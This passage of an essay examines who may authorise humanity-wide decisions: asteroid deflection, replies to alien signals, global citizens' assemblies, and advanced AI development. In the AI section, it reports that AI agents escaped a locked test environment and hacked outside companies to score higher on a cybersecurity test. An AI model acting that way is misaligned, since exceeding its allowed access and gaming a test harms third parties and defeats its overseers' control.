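| Preparations begin on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The two groups describe the 1 per cent threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people and telling them too late. They set the 20-metre limit after an asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. The blast had surprising effects, sending more than 1,000 people to hospital, mostly with cuts from broken glass.

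These choices involve values as well as astronomy. Taken literally, the thresholds would not require a warning about an asteroid with a 0.5 per cent chance of killing a billion people, even though the expected toll is five million deaths. Astronomers would surely give a warning anyway, but the omission is a reason for people outside the space agencies to examine the thresholds.

Neither group can order a launch. In *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*, Drube and Harris of the German Aerospace Center asked at what level of the UN national representatives could authorise a mission, and whether a country defending itself would need permission. *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (2023) still described the political and legal arrangements as inadequate. In practice, the decision would begin with whichever governments had a suitable rocket.

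### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. In early 2025, its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 reached 3.1 per cent. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) puts its width at 60 metres, enough to devastate a city. The asteroid prompted the International Asteroid Warning Network's first threat communication, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

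At that size and probability, the asteroid passed the thresholds for a warning and for planning a mission, but not the 10 per cent threshold for preparations on the ground. In February 2025, further observations ruled out an Earth impact.

The estimated odds of an asteroid impact often rise before they fall. Astronomers at first know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide zone, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that zone that Earth occupies. New observations shrink the zone, so Earth fills more of it and the odds go up. Usually the zone then shrinks until it no longer includes Earth, and the odds drop to zero. A government that launched a spacecraft when the odds first rose would nearly always waste its money.

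The same observations left a chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon, which later calculations put at 4.3 per cent. By February 2026 it was too faint for other telescopes, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February. NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that the asteroid would miss the lunar surface by 21,200 kilometres. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that astronomers have since ruled out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

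IAWN's steering committee was meeting in Vienna during the second of those observations. It decided that an impact elsewhere does not require a formal alert, although a danger to people there might justify one, according to IAWN's *Summary* (2026). The committee also noted that the asteroid could next be seen from the ground in June 2028.

That date would have mattered a lot if Earth had still been at risk when the asteroid faded from view in 2025. Governments could have started building a spacecraft for a threat that would probably disappear, or waited until 2028 and had only four and a half years left before the possible impact. There is no agreed procedure for deciding who would have made that choice.

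### Moving the point of impact

Time matters because a small push has a larger effect the longer the asteroid travels afterwards. For a push along its direction of travel, a rough rule is

shift in position ≈ 3 × change in speed × time before impact

Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years before impact moves it by about 9,500 kilometres, which is more than Earth's radius and could make it miss. The same push one year before impact moves it by only about 950 kilometres, so it would still hit Earth, but perhaps in a different country.

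*Mission Analysis For the Ion Beam Deflection of Fictitious Asteroid 2015PDC* (2015) analyzes an invented case of an asteroid heading for New Delhi. A spacecraft would hover near the asteroid and push it with a stream of charged particles. Less than 15 months of pushing could move the impact to the Punjab region of Pakistan, where casualties and damage would be about a tenth as great. With more time, the spacecraft could move the impact to central Afghanistan, the nearest unpopulated region, but the impact point would first have to cross densely populated parts of Pakistan.

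The study suggests that India could pay Pakistan a toll and Afghanistan a fee. These payments would provide some compensation, but the Taliban have ruled Afghanistan since 2021 without holding an election, so by Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, their agreement would give India no moral permission to use Afghan land. India would have to justify the plan to the people living nearby, for instance by paying them directly and helping them leave.

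Several countries might also deflect the same asteroid in turn. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) imagines one state pushing an asteroid away from itself and a second pushing it again, so that it lands in the ocean and causes a tsunami in a third state that was not originally in danger. Each government would have protected its own citizens, which most people think is its job. The risk to other states is a strong reason to require joint approval, even when one country has the rocket and the best claim to self-defence.

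A country hit by a diverted asteroid could seek compensation under the Liability Convention of 1972, which makes a launching state pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. The claim could be disputed because the spacecraft would cause the damage only indirectly, through the asteroid. SMPAG's legal working group thinks the launching state would ordinarily still be liable, but recommends that governments discuss the question before a mission (SMPAG 2021).

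### Nuclear devices

A nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a large asteroid at short notice, but several treaties present legal obstacles. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space. The legal group of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) thinks this covers a device meant for an asteroid, since the same device could destroy a city. *Planetary Defence*, a chapter in a book on space law, calls this debatable because a kitchen knife isn't considered a weapon until someone uses it with hostile intent. It also describes the lawyer James Green's view that a state may launch a device straight at an asteroid but may not keep one waiting in space.

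The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is much clearer. It prohibits "any other nuclear explosion" in outer space as well as weapon tests, so it covers peaceful explosions too. Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and India are parties to it, but China, France and North Korea are not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from giving a nuclear device to other countries, which rules out some kinds of joint mission.

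The ban protects people who have no part in the decision. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific cut off electricity in Hawaii and disabled six satellites, some of them British or Soviet. An explosion far from Earth would be less dangerous to others, but the rocket carrying the device could fail during launch.

### The case for emergency authority

The Security Council could lift these restrictions. If it found a "threat to the peace", it could authorise or even require a nuclear mission, and its decision would override other treaties. That phrase could be stretched to cover an asteroid, since the Council applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. The General Assembly could support a mission if the Council failed to act, though it could not suspend a treaty.

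The argument for such power is that a rule is indefensible if it lets one permanent member of the Security Council block the launch of a spacecraft that could stop an asteroid otherwise certain to kill millions of people. *Planetary Defence* argues that states have a general duty to rescue people in distress, as ships do at sea, and criticises SMPAG's legal group for treating help as optional. Under that duty, a country with a rocket ready could have to launch it, but no country would have to develop a deflection system.

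The obvious danger is that a powerful government could declare an emergency whenever it wanted to ignore everyone else. International law therefore limits the excuses available to a state that breaks a treaty. SMPAG's legal group considers three of them:

- *Distress* applies when there is no other reasonable way to save lives, and only if the act doesn't endanger more lives than it may save.
- *Necessity* applies when breaking the rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm other states' essential interests.
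- *Consent* removes the complaint of any state that supports the mission, but states that object or stay silent can still complain.

The legal defense of necessity is hardest to use in the cases that most need a decision. Deflecting an asteroid works best many years before impact, when the danger hardly seems imminent. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain, but an impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 was never close to certain. Necessity also would not excuse a plan that might shift the impact to another country, because the plan would seriously harm that country's essential interests.

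Constitutional lawyers have proposed other limits for emergencies within states. Under Bruce Ackerman's 2004 scheme, a legislature must keep renewing emergency powers, and each renewal needs a larger majority, up to 80 per cent. This suits detention without trial, which a government can end at any time, but it could be disastrous for a mission to deflect an asteroid. If support collapsed after a year of pushing, the spacecraft might stop while the predicted impact point was in Pakistan.

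Most of the control therefore has to come before launch. I think the authorising body should publish the orbit and the path the impact point would follow, hear from every country along that path, and agree on compensation and on what to do if the spacecraft fails halfway. Buchanan and Keohane's demand for public justification suits this case well because outside astronomers could check the figures. If a veto still blocked a mission that met these conditions, I think a state could be justified in acting to prevent mass deaths, provided it did not shift the danger to anyone else.

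### The same rocket, pointed the other way

Carl Sagan, who had chaired the Voyager committee, feared the ability to deflect asteroids more than the asteroids themselves. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, which would be harder, but not vastly harder. They gave the example of asteroid 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer into Earth in 2070.

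Only about one of the large asteroids then known would pass close enough each century for an attacker to use. But astronomers were planning to catalogue nearly all of the estimated 2,000, and with a full list an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one. The survey that protects people would therefore also make an attack easier.

Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a natural impact large enough to disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. They thought misuse was probably much more likely, since "madmen exist" and some have governed powerful countries. They advised carrying out the survey but building nothing until it found a real threat. Astronomers would probably have decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk.

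That argument is persuasive for asteroids a kilometre or more across, most of which astronomers have now found, but weaker for smaller ones. Astronomers would have had eight years' warning of an impact by 2024 YR4, but in July 2019 they noticed an asteroid between 57 and 130 metres wide only a day before it passed Earth at less than a fifth of the Moon's distance. Their estimate of misuse was also a guess, and a country that wants to destroy its enemies already has faster weapons that are easier to aim.

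Governments have not followed the advice to wait. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of another asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Dimorphos posed no threat to Earth, and a single impact of that size could redirect a large asteroid into Earth only if the asteroid was already going to pass extremely close. A stock of nuclear devices ready for launch would be much more dangerous.

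Sagan and Ostro thought it wildly unrealistic to entrust asteroid-deflection technology to the UN alone, or to spread it among many countries in the hope that they would restrain one another. They also wondered whether every country would receive the data on asteroid orbits. There has been some progress on this. In autumn 2025, 130 participants in an IAWN campaign contributed more than 28,000 observations of a single asteroid. With so many observers, a government would find it hard to redirect a bright asteroid in secret. But if they found one that had been redirected toward Earth, someone would still need a rocket to push it off course.

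## Experts, governments, referendums and citizens' assemblies

Only a few governments could launch a rocket at an asteroid, so they would largely control what happened. A signal from another civilisation would allow more choice about who decides, since many people could answer it and nobody would have to do so quickly. Hatfield and Trueblood compare four ways of deciding how to respond: leaving it to scientists, leaving it to elected representatives and governments, holding a referendum, or setting up a *citizens' assembly*. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot to mirror a population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

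| Who decides | Who takes part | Who sets the question | How long it takes | What it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Specialists picked by their peers or by governments | Usually the scientists | Days or weeks | Only those who choose to comply |
| Governments | Ministers and diplomats | The governments | Days in an emergency, otherwise often years | States, through treaties or the Security Council |
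| Referendum | Every adult who is allowed to vote | Whoever drafts the ballot | Probably more than a year | Nothing, unless a law or treaty gives it force |
| Citizens' assembly | About 100 people | The organisers or their sponsor | About six months after the lottery begins | Nothing, unless an institution agrees to act on it |

The six-month figure comes from a world assembly that met in 2026. The other times are rough estimates, and nobody has held a world referendum.

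### How each of them fails

Scientists can mistake a value judgement, such as whether to risk answering a signal, for a technical question. They disagree about that risk as much as anyone, so whoever picks the team of scientists could determine the answer in advance, for instance by choosing only people who have already sent messages.

Governments would probably take charge of a reply to extraterrestrials, even though they can fail by reaching no decision or by treating the reply as a contest between states. Hatfield and Trueblood looked at the COVID-19 pandemic as a rehearsal for first contact, because it was also a worldwide scientific crisis that caught people unprepared. British politicians kept the decisions about lockdowns for themselves, and few people demanded a vote on them. The most popular petition about Brexit had some six million signatures, and the most popular one about the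 pandemic had about a tenth as many. Scientists outside the government's advisory group set up a rival group, and the public soon learned that scientific advice can conflict.

A referendum gives a lot of power to whoever writes the question. In 2010 voters in Denver, Colorado, decided whether their city should set up a seven-person commission on UFOs, in the only official referendum on a related subject that Hatfield and Trueblood know of. Campaigners needed 3,973 signatures to put the question on the ballot. Of the 176,130 people who voted on it, 82 per cent rejected the proposal. Voters could refuse what a small group had proposed, but they could not propose an alternative.

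The size of a world referendum may be manageable. More than five billion adults might be eligible, and nearly 615 million people voted in India's 2019 general election alone. But India has one election commission, while a world referendum would rely on national governments to run the polls and count the ballots, including governments that rig their own elections.

Citizens' assemblies let their members study a subject before giving an opinion, but they leave out almost everyone else. Hatfield and Trueblood call them a reasonably efficient way to consult the public, but one that lacks the broad legitimacy of mass participation.

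### What people in Britain preferred

The polling company Survation surveyed 2,000 UK adults for Hatfield and Trueblood between 2 and 5 September 2019. It asked them to imagine that scientists had received an unambiguous message from aliens on a distant planet, and to choose how humanity's response should be decided. Astronomy's *How COVID-19 is preparing humanity for first contact* reports that 39 per cent chose a team of scientists, 15 per cent elected representatives, 11 per cent a planet-wide referendum and 11 per cent a citizens' assembly. Another 23 per cent didn't know.

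Survation also asked how people would vote in a planet-wide referendum on whether to reply. Fifty-six per cent said they would vote to make contact, 13 per cent would vote against, 10 per cent would not vote and 21 per cent didn't know. In total, 69 per cent said they would vote, but only 11 per cent thought a referendum was the best way to decide, so a high turnout would not show that people approved of the procedure.

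Survation weighted the sample by age, sex, region, income, education and past votes, and the answers varied little between these groups. But the survey covered only one country and took place during the Brexit crisis. Hatfield and Trueblood found that the people they talked to were unhappy with both politicians and referendums, which may have made scientists look better by comparison. The question also forced people to choose one option. When the researchers asked it in person, most people tried to suggest a mixture. Others proposed flipping a coin, or leaving the decision to children, the Queen or the broadcaster David Attenborough.

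The results were similar at a science festival, a stargazing event and two schools, and in a Twitter poll by the British Science Association. This is weak confirmation, because most of those audiences were already interested in science.

In 2020 Hatfield and Trueblood knew of no comparable poll on who should decide. A 2015 YouGov poll on whether to make contact found 46 per cent of British people in favour, 33 per cent against and 21 per cent unsure. Hatfield and Trueblood consider this consistent with their own result, since more people were in favour than against in both polls. But the share against was more than twice as large in the YouGov poll, so opinion may depend a good deal on the wording or on recent news.

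Other polling suggests that the 11 per cent for a citizens' assembly does not reflect hostility to the idea. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in France, Germany, the UK and the United States. On average, 77 per cent of people thought it important that their governments create assemblies to debate national laws. Pew asked about assemblies that make recommendations, whereas Survation made people choose between an assembly and a team of scientists.

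### Why a preference for scientists does not put them in charge

BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact* reports that Trueblood wondered whether people chose scientists out of fear or because they wanted someone who understood the subject. Either motive would make sense, but the survey measured only perceived legitimacy, and being seen as legitimate doesn't give scientists the right to decide.

Even in Britain, most people did not choose scientists. If everyone there had, they would still have been less than 1 per cent of humanity, with no power to appoint a decider for everyone else. The respondents also did not appoint anybody, because they were answering a question about an imaginary event without knowing who would be on the team or how anyone could remove its members. A particular team would be authorised if people all over the world knowingly gave it the job and could take it away again.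 A poll can help to predict whether people would give a team the job.

Hatfield and Trueblood do not want scientists to decide alone. They quote the view, which they attribute to Churchill, that scientists should be "on tap, but not on top". They propose that a team of scientists, nominated by broad regions such as the global north and south rather than by countries, drive the process. The team would consult the public through polls and citizens' assemblies, and ideally work with elected politicians who already specialise in science, such as the heads of parliamentary science committees.

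This would bring in people with different skills, but a team that drives the process sounds more like a decision-maker than an adviser. It is also unclear who could nominate anyone for the global south, which has no single government. A politician who leads a science committee in London was elected by one British constituency, and many countries have no freely elected parliament that could supply a counterpart. The proposal is more convincing as a division of labour, in which scientists establish the facts, the public weighs the options, and some other body with a right to decide makes the final choice.

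### The Global Assembly of 2021

The first citizens' assembly for the whole world met online in autumn 2021 to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, using surveys, observation and 48 interviews. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation was not fully independent, but it openly discusses what went wrong.

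A computer picked 100 points on the map at random, weighted by population. China and India got 18 each, and the rest fell in 47 other countries. None fell on a Pacific island, although rising seas threaten several. Local organisations near each point recruited a total of 675 candidates. A second lottery then picked one person per point so that the group matched the world's population in sex, age, education and attitudes to climate change.

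The selection of participants was not fully random. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and candidates. But lockdowns prevented many recruiters from knocking on doors, and one in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Some recruited friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances instead, so people who knew a local charity had a better chance of being selected.

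Members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks on the assembly, and each received $600. They reported learning a lot, but many treated it as a class, with the facilitators as teachers. Most of the expert evidence came as recorded videos, so members had little chance to question the speakers.

About a third of the members had answered "no" when asked whether climate change was a global crisis. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. They also found no deep criticism of capitalism, and little about adapting to a warmer world. They suspect that the assembly's committee of experts narrowed the debate by concentrating on what people could do in the next five years. Some members may also have answered "no" because they knew little about the subject. Either way, an assembly whose members match the world's population in age and schooling may not reproduce its disagreements.

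The members wrote a *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, and the organisers presented a draft at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the assembly, but it had no formal route into the negotiations, and two of its organisers accepted that its impact there was probably limited. The organisers had partly chosen this position, because the assembly aimed to build citizen power independent of institutions (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), which made it harder for governments to control but also easier for them to ignore.

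The broad question also produced broad recommendations, which gave negotiators little to accept or reject. The clearest effects were on the members, who reported making changes in their own lives, and on later organisers, who learned that a world assembly was possible.

### The assembly of 2026

According to Democracy Without Borders, the organisers planned local assemblies on food for 2025, whose results would inform a second world assembly. Brazil, which hosted the COP30 climate conference that November, gave the project an official connection that its predecessor had lacked. The press release *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (PR Newswire, 2025) promised ordinary citizens "a direct, formal role in shaping international climate policy".

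*The Civic Assembly*, by the Global Citizens' Assembly, states that the new lottery had to include at least 60 countries and gave slightly more places to those most vulnerable to climate change, which should make them less likely to be left out again. The 105 members met online for 42 hours between 17 January and 14 March 2026. They agreed on 22 calls to action, which policymakers, scientists and journalists received during London Climate Action Week in June, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

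The Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead* announced that the assembly was also due to report back at the UN climate talks in Bonn and at COP31 in November 2026. This is a real improvement on 2021, but the "formal role" is a chance to be heard, and no government has to follow the advice. Rich Wilson, who co-founded the assembly, wrote in January in *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80, Can Ordinary Citizens Change How* that discussions on AI would follow later in the year. He presents the assembly as a way to act where governments increasingly cannot, though so far it has only made recommendations.

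### Meta's forums

Companies can organise much larger discussions. Meta, which owns Facebook, held one on bullying in virtual reality with over 6,000 people in 32 countries. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) calls it probably the largest deliberative exercise ever. In another forum, in October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The method, *deliberative polling*, is to survey people before and after they discuss a subject to see how their opinions change.

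Participants' views of AI changed modestly. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 per cent beforehand to 54.4 per cent afterwards, a net change of about 18 people. Participants in the other three countries started out more favourable and also became more so. Because opinions can shift over a few weeks for other reasons, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also surveyed a control group that did not join the discussions.

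Even if the effect is real, people's opinions of AI may have improved either because they understood it better or because the forum's materials presented it favourably. The change suited the sponsor, which sells AI products, though that does not prove bias.

The wording of the questions is a greater concern. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2024 forum about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. The forum asked participants how these agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences", but not whether they should. Similarly, Bebo's users could vote in 2008 on what to send into space but not on whether to send anything.

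### Can a hundred people stand in for eight billion?

Critics of world assemblies often start with their size. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which opinion is about evenly divided, the usual margin of error is

margin of error ≈ 1 ÷ √n

With 100 people, the result usually falls within 10 percentage points of the true figure, and with 1,000 people, within about three. Population size hardly matters, so 100 people represent eight billion about as well as they represent a large city.

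Ten points is still a lot for an irreversible decision. Suppose 55 per cent of the world's people opposed replying to a signal. A random group of 100 would contain a majority in favour about 13 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people, that would happen less than once in a thousand draws. Small groups can also miss whole peoples. A minority making up 1 per cent of humanity, about 82 million people, would have no member in 37 per cent of 100-person assemblies.

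The organisers reply in the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* that they want a good discussion rather than mass participation, and that a smaller group makes this easier. That is a fair defence of an assembly that proposes options or finds objections, but not of one that settles a close question by vote. Several assemblies working separately would be more reliable, and if they disagreed, governments would know not to rely on any one of them.

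Separate assemblies run by different people would also help with the objection that organisers frame the debate. DemocracyNext recommends in its guide to preparing an assembly that an organisation at arm's length from the commissioning body should run it. Meta's chatbot forum partly followed this model, since Meta sponsored it but the Behavioural Insights Team designed and ran it. But an independent operator can do little if the question leaves out the most important option. An assembly on replying to aliens should be able to recommend silence, and to change the question if its members think it is the wrong one.

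Translation is a more practical problem. About 64 per cent of the members of the 2021 assembly needed a translator, and they spoke at least 13 languages. One member from South Asia, who understood Hindi, noticed a translator giving opinions that the speaker had not expressed. Translators reduced other members' long stories to a sentence. Curato and colleagues recommend training translators, checking their work and letting people who share a language talk in it. These measures would help, but they take time and money and cannot remove every inequality. For example, one woman travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to join the discussions, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

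The lack of binding power is easier to defend. The other eight billion people did not choose the members and cannot dismiss them, so a lottery alone gives the members no right to decide for everyone, though they can still advise whoever has that right. Governments could promise beforehand to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, which would make the advice harder to ignore without giving the 100 members the power to decide.

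### If a signal arrived tomorrow

Suppose astronomers confirm that a radio signal from a planet 100 light years away is artificial. Their most urgent job in the first week is to keep recording it, because it might stop. In 1977 a telescope in Ohio picked up the strong "Wow!" signal for 72 seconds, and nobody has detected it since. Observatories around the world have to take turns recording, because Earth's rotation carries the source out of any one telescope's view.

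Scientists could publish their data on a signal from 100 light years away and explain what they know, but they could not stop anyone from replying. National governments could do more, because they license radio transmitters and own or fund many of the most powerful ones. Within days, each could tell its own observatories not to answer. The Security Council could try to make such a ban binding on every country, though it would first have to find that a signal from so far away threatened the peace. It can move fast when its members agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to stop the financing of terrorism.

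A temporary ban on replies needs less support than a reply does, because governments can lift it later, but it should come with a deadline for the consultation to report. A referendum or a citizens' assembly could do nothing useful this early. Pollsters could survey people in a few days, but they would mostly measure shock.

During the first year, scientists could try to decode the signal and establish what it reveals about its senders. Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly could settle the procedure that the astronomers' declaration leaves open, including who drafts the options and who makes the final decision. Citizens' assemblies could start work once they had evidence to consider. At the pace of the 2026 assembly, several could report within the year. Repeated surveys in many countries could show whether opinion was settling.

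Over the first decade, governments could negotiate a treaty on replies and put it to their parliaments, and some could hold referendums on it. They should decide whether to reply before anyone composes the message, so that people who favour silence aren't limited to choosing between messages. If they decide to reply, the writers could then spend years on the words. If they decide against it, they could agree to reconsider after a fixed period, since new evidence might change people's minds.

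None of this would delay the conversation much. The senders would already wait at least 200 years for our reply, so ten years of discussion would add at most 5 per cent. If their planet were 12 light years away, the same ten years would add about 42 per cent to a 24-year wait. That is a better reason to hurry but still not a strong one, because we would lose the conversation only if the senders stopped listening between 24 and 34 years after they transmitted.

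Hatfield and Trueblood warn that some decisions would have to be quick, especially in a "take me to your leader" scenario. That is true if visitors or a working probe turn up nearby, because a conversation could begin within minutes. A distant signal could also contain a warning that people would need to act on at once, but they could do so without replying.

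## Who may commit humanity to advanced AI

Humanity could take ten years to decide how to answer a distant signal, but the companies building advanced AI release new models every few months. Dario Amodei, who runs one of these companies, Anthropic, thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes this mainly to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

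In November 2025 an interviewer on the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one," Amodei answered. "Honestly, no one." In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but OpenAI has never held such an election.

Critics of the companies can turn these admissions into an argument:

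1. Building AI that surpasses people may affect everyone gravely and irreversibly.
2. Nobody may do such a thing without authorisation from the people affected or their representatives.
3. AI developers have no such authorisation.
4. Therefore AI developers have no right to build it on their own decision.

The argument is about who decides. It would not apply to a company that had approval from someone entitled to give it.

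### Is the danger serious enough?

Some people reject the first premise because earlier warnings proved wrong. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and it did no great harm. That is a good reason to ask for evidence with each new warning, but a false alarm about spam is a poor guide to the risks of a system that could outperform everyone.

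In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that those systems could end humanity.

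Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology can still reject the first premise. The companies would find this much harder, because many of them aim to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company that promises its investors such a system cannot easily claim to the public that little will change.

### Permission from the law and from customers

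The companies can also say that they obey the law and that elected governments could stop them but have chosen not to. In the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, they need little permission. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which government review of new models before release is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that he had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

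Congress does not authorise the building of superintelligence merely by not forbidding it. Congress could expressly approve it, but about 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States and cannot vote for Congress.

Customers are a more international group, and huge numbers of them use AI products by choice, but they are choosing the current product. Someone who buys an airline ticket does not approve a test of an experimental engine over a city, and the people living below have not even bought a ticket. The Obsolete newsletter post *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist, and that any legitimate democratic process would start with the second question.

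### The people who would die waiting

Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who are ill now have a great deal at stake in how fast AI develops, and a public that considered only the dangers would ignore these people.

How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A one-year delay would then cost 10 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by

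10 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.12 percentage points

Someone who thinks a year of safety research could cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4 would favour the delay, and someone who thinks the risk is already one in a million would oppose it. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the calculation leaves out future people. Counting them would favour caution.

This reply is a strong argument against delay for its own sake, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to developers. Patients, their families and everyone else at risk could weigh these things themselves or through representatives. A company that weighs them alone is in the position of the physicists before the Trinity test, who decided how much risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we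 would stop". That may well be sincere, but Anthropic itself would decide when to stop.

### If one company stops, will another build it?

Developers most often reply that refusing would achieve nothing because a less careful rival would go ahead. Amodei adds that a careful company at the front can lead others to adopt better practices, since they compete for the same staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's approach also encourages others to race to superintelligence, which is not worth it if even Anthropic's own safety standards are inadequate.

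Whether rivals are really trapped in a race depends on what they want. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, argues that the AI race is closer to a *stag hunt*, where hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will settle for a hare.

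Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *q* is the chance that all the others slow down, a company should join them when

10 × q > 4, or q > 0.4

To slow down, a company with one rival needs to be only 40 per cent confident that the rival will too. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be about 83 per cent likely to slow down, because 0.83 to the fifth power is about 0.4. Inspections that make cheating visible could therefore make a large difference. But if a company values beating its slower rivals at 12, it faces a prisoner's dilemma that trust alone won't solve, because it will race even if it is certain they will all hold back.

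Altman and Amodei both say they favour a slower pace, so their companies may be in a stag hunt, where each would prefer to slow down if the other did too. The US and Chinese governments look less willing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's answer to the proposed slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times newspaper called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

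Even if a rival were certain to go ahead, that would not authorise a company to do the same. It could at most excuse taking part, and only if taking part made the outcome safer. A company that relies on this excuse should also want an enforceable agreement that would stop everyone, since it claims to be racing only because no such agreement exists.

### How AI differs from a message to the stars

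Building a superintelligent system resembles contacting extraterrestrials in that it could affect people who never agreed to it and cannot leave, a few organisations own the necessary equipment, and specialists disagree about whether the newcomer would be friendly. But a message leaves Earth at a particular moment, while companies approach superintelligence through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. No single step seems to need the world's permission, and it may be too late to ask for it once a step obviously does.

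Small steps also have an advantage, since people can learn from each one and stop. A legislature could use this by requiring approval at fixed points. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay includes such a proposal. Under it, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. A developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose files it has published for anyone to copy.

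A public decision about AI is more practical than one about sending messages to other stars, because regulators already know who the leading AI developers are, such as Anthropic, and where they work. Governments might one day have to find an amateur with a powerful transmitter. But it is also harder to simply say no to AI, because some doctors already use it and its possible benefits are much larger and more certain than those of sending a message to Luyten's Star.

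The comparison is worse for the developers because they stand to profit. The people who sent messages into space had little to gain by sending them first, whereas Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone means well and some make mistakes, and a developer's mistakes about safety are likely to favour continuing.

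### Who has claimed a say

Several groups have claimed a part in the decision since 2025:

| Claim | Who authorised it | Who can hold it to account | Who has no part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Each signatory, for themselves | Nobody | Everyone who did not sign |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Each signatory, for themselves | Nobody, apart from their employers | Everyone outside the AI companies |
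| Amodei's proposals | Nobody outside Anthropic | Anthropic's board and shareholders | Almost everyone |
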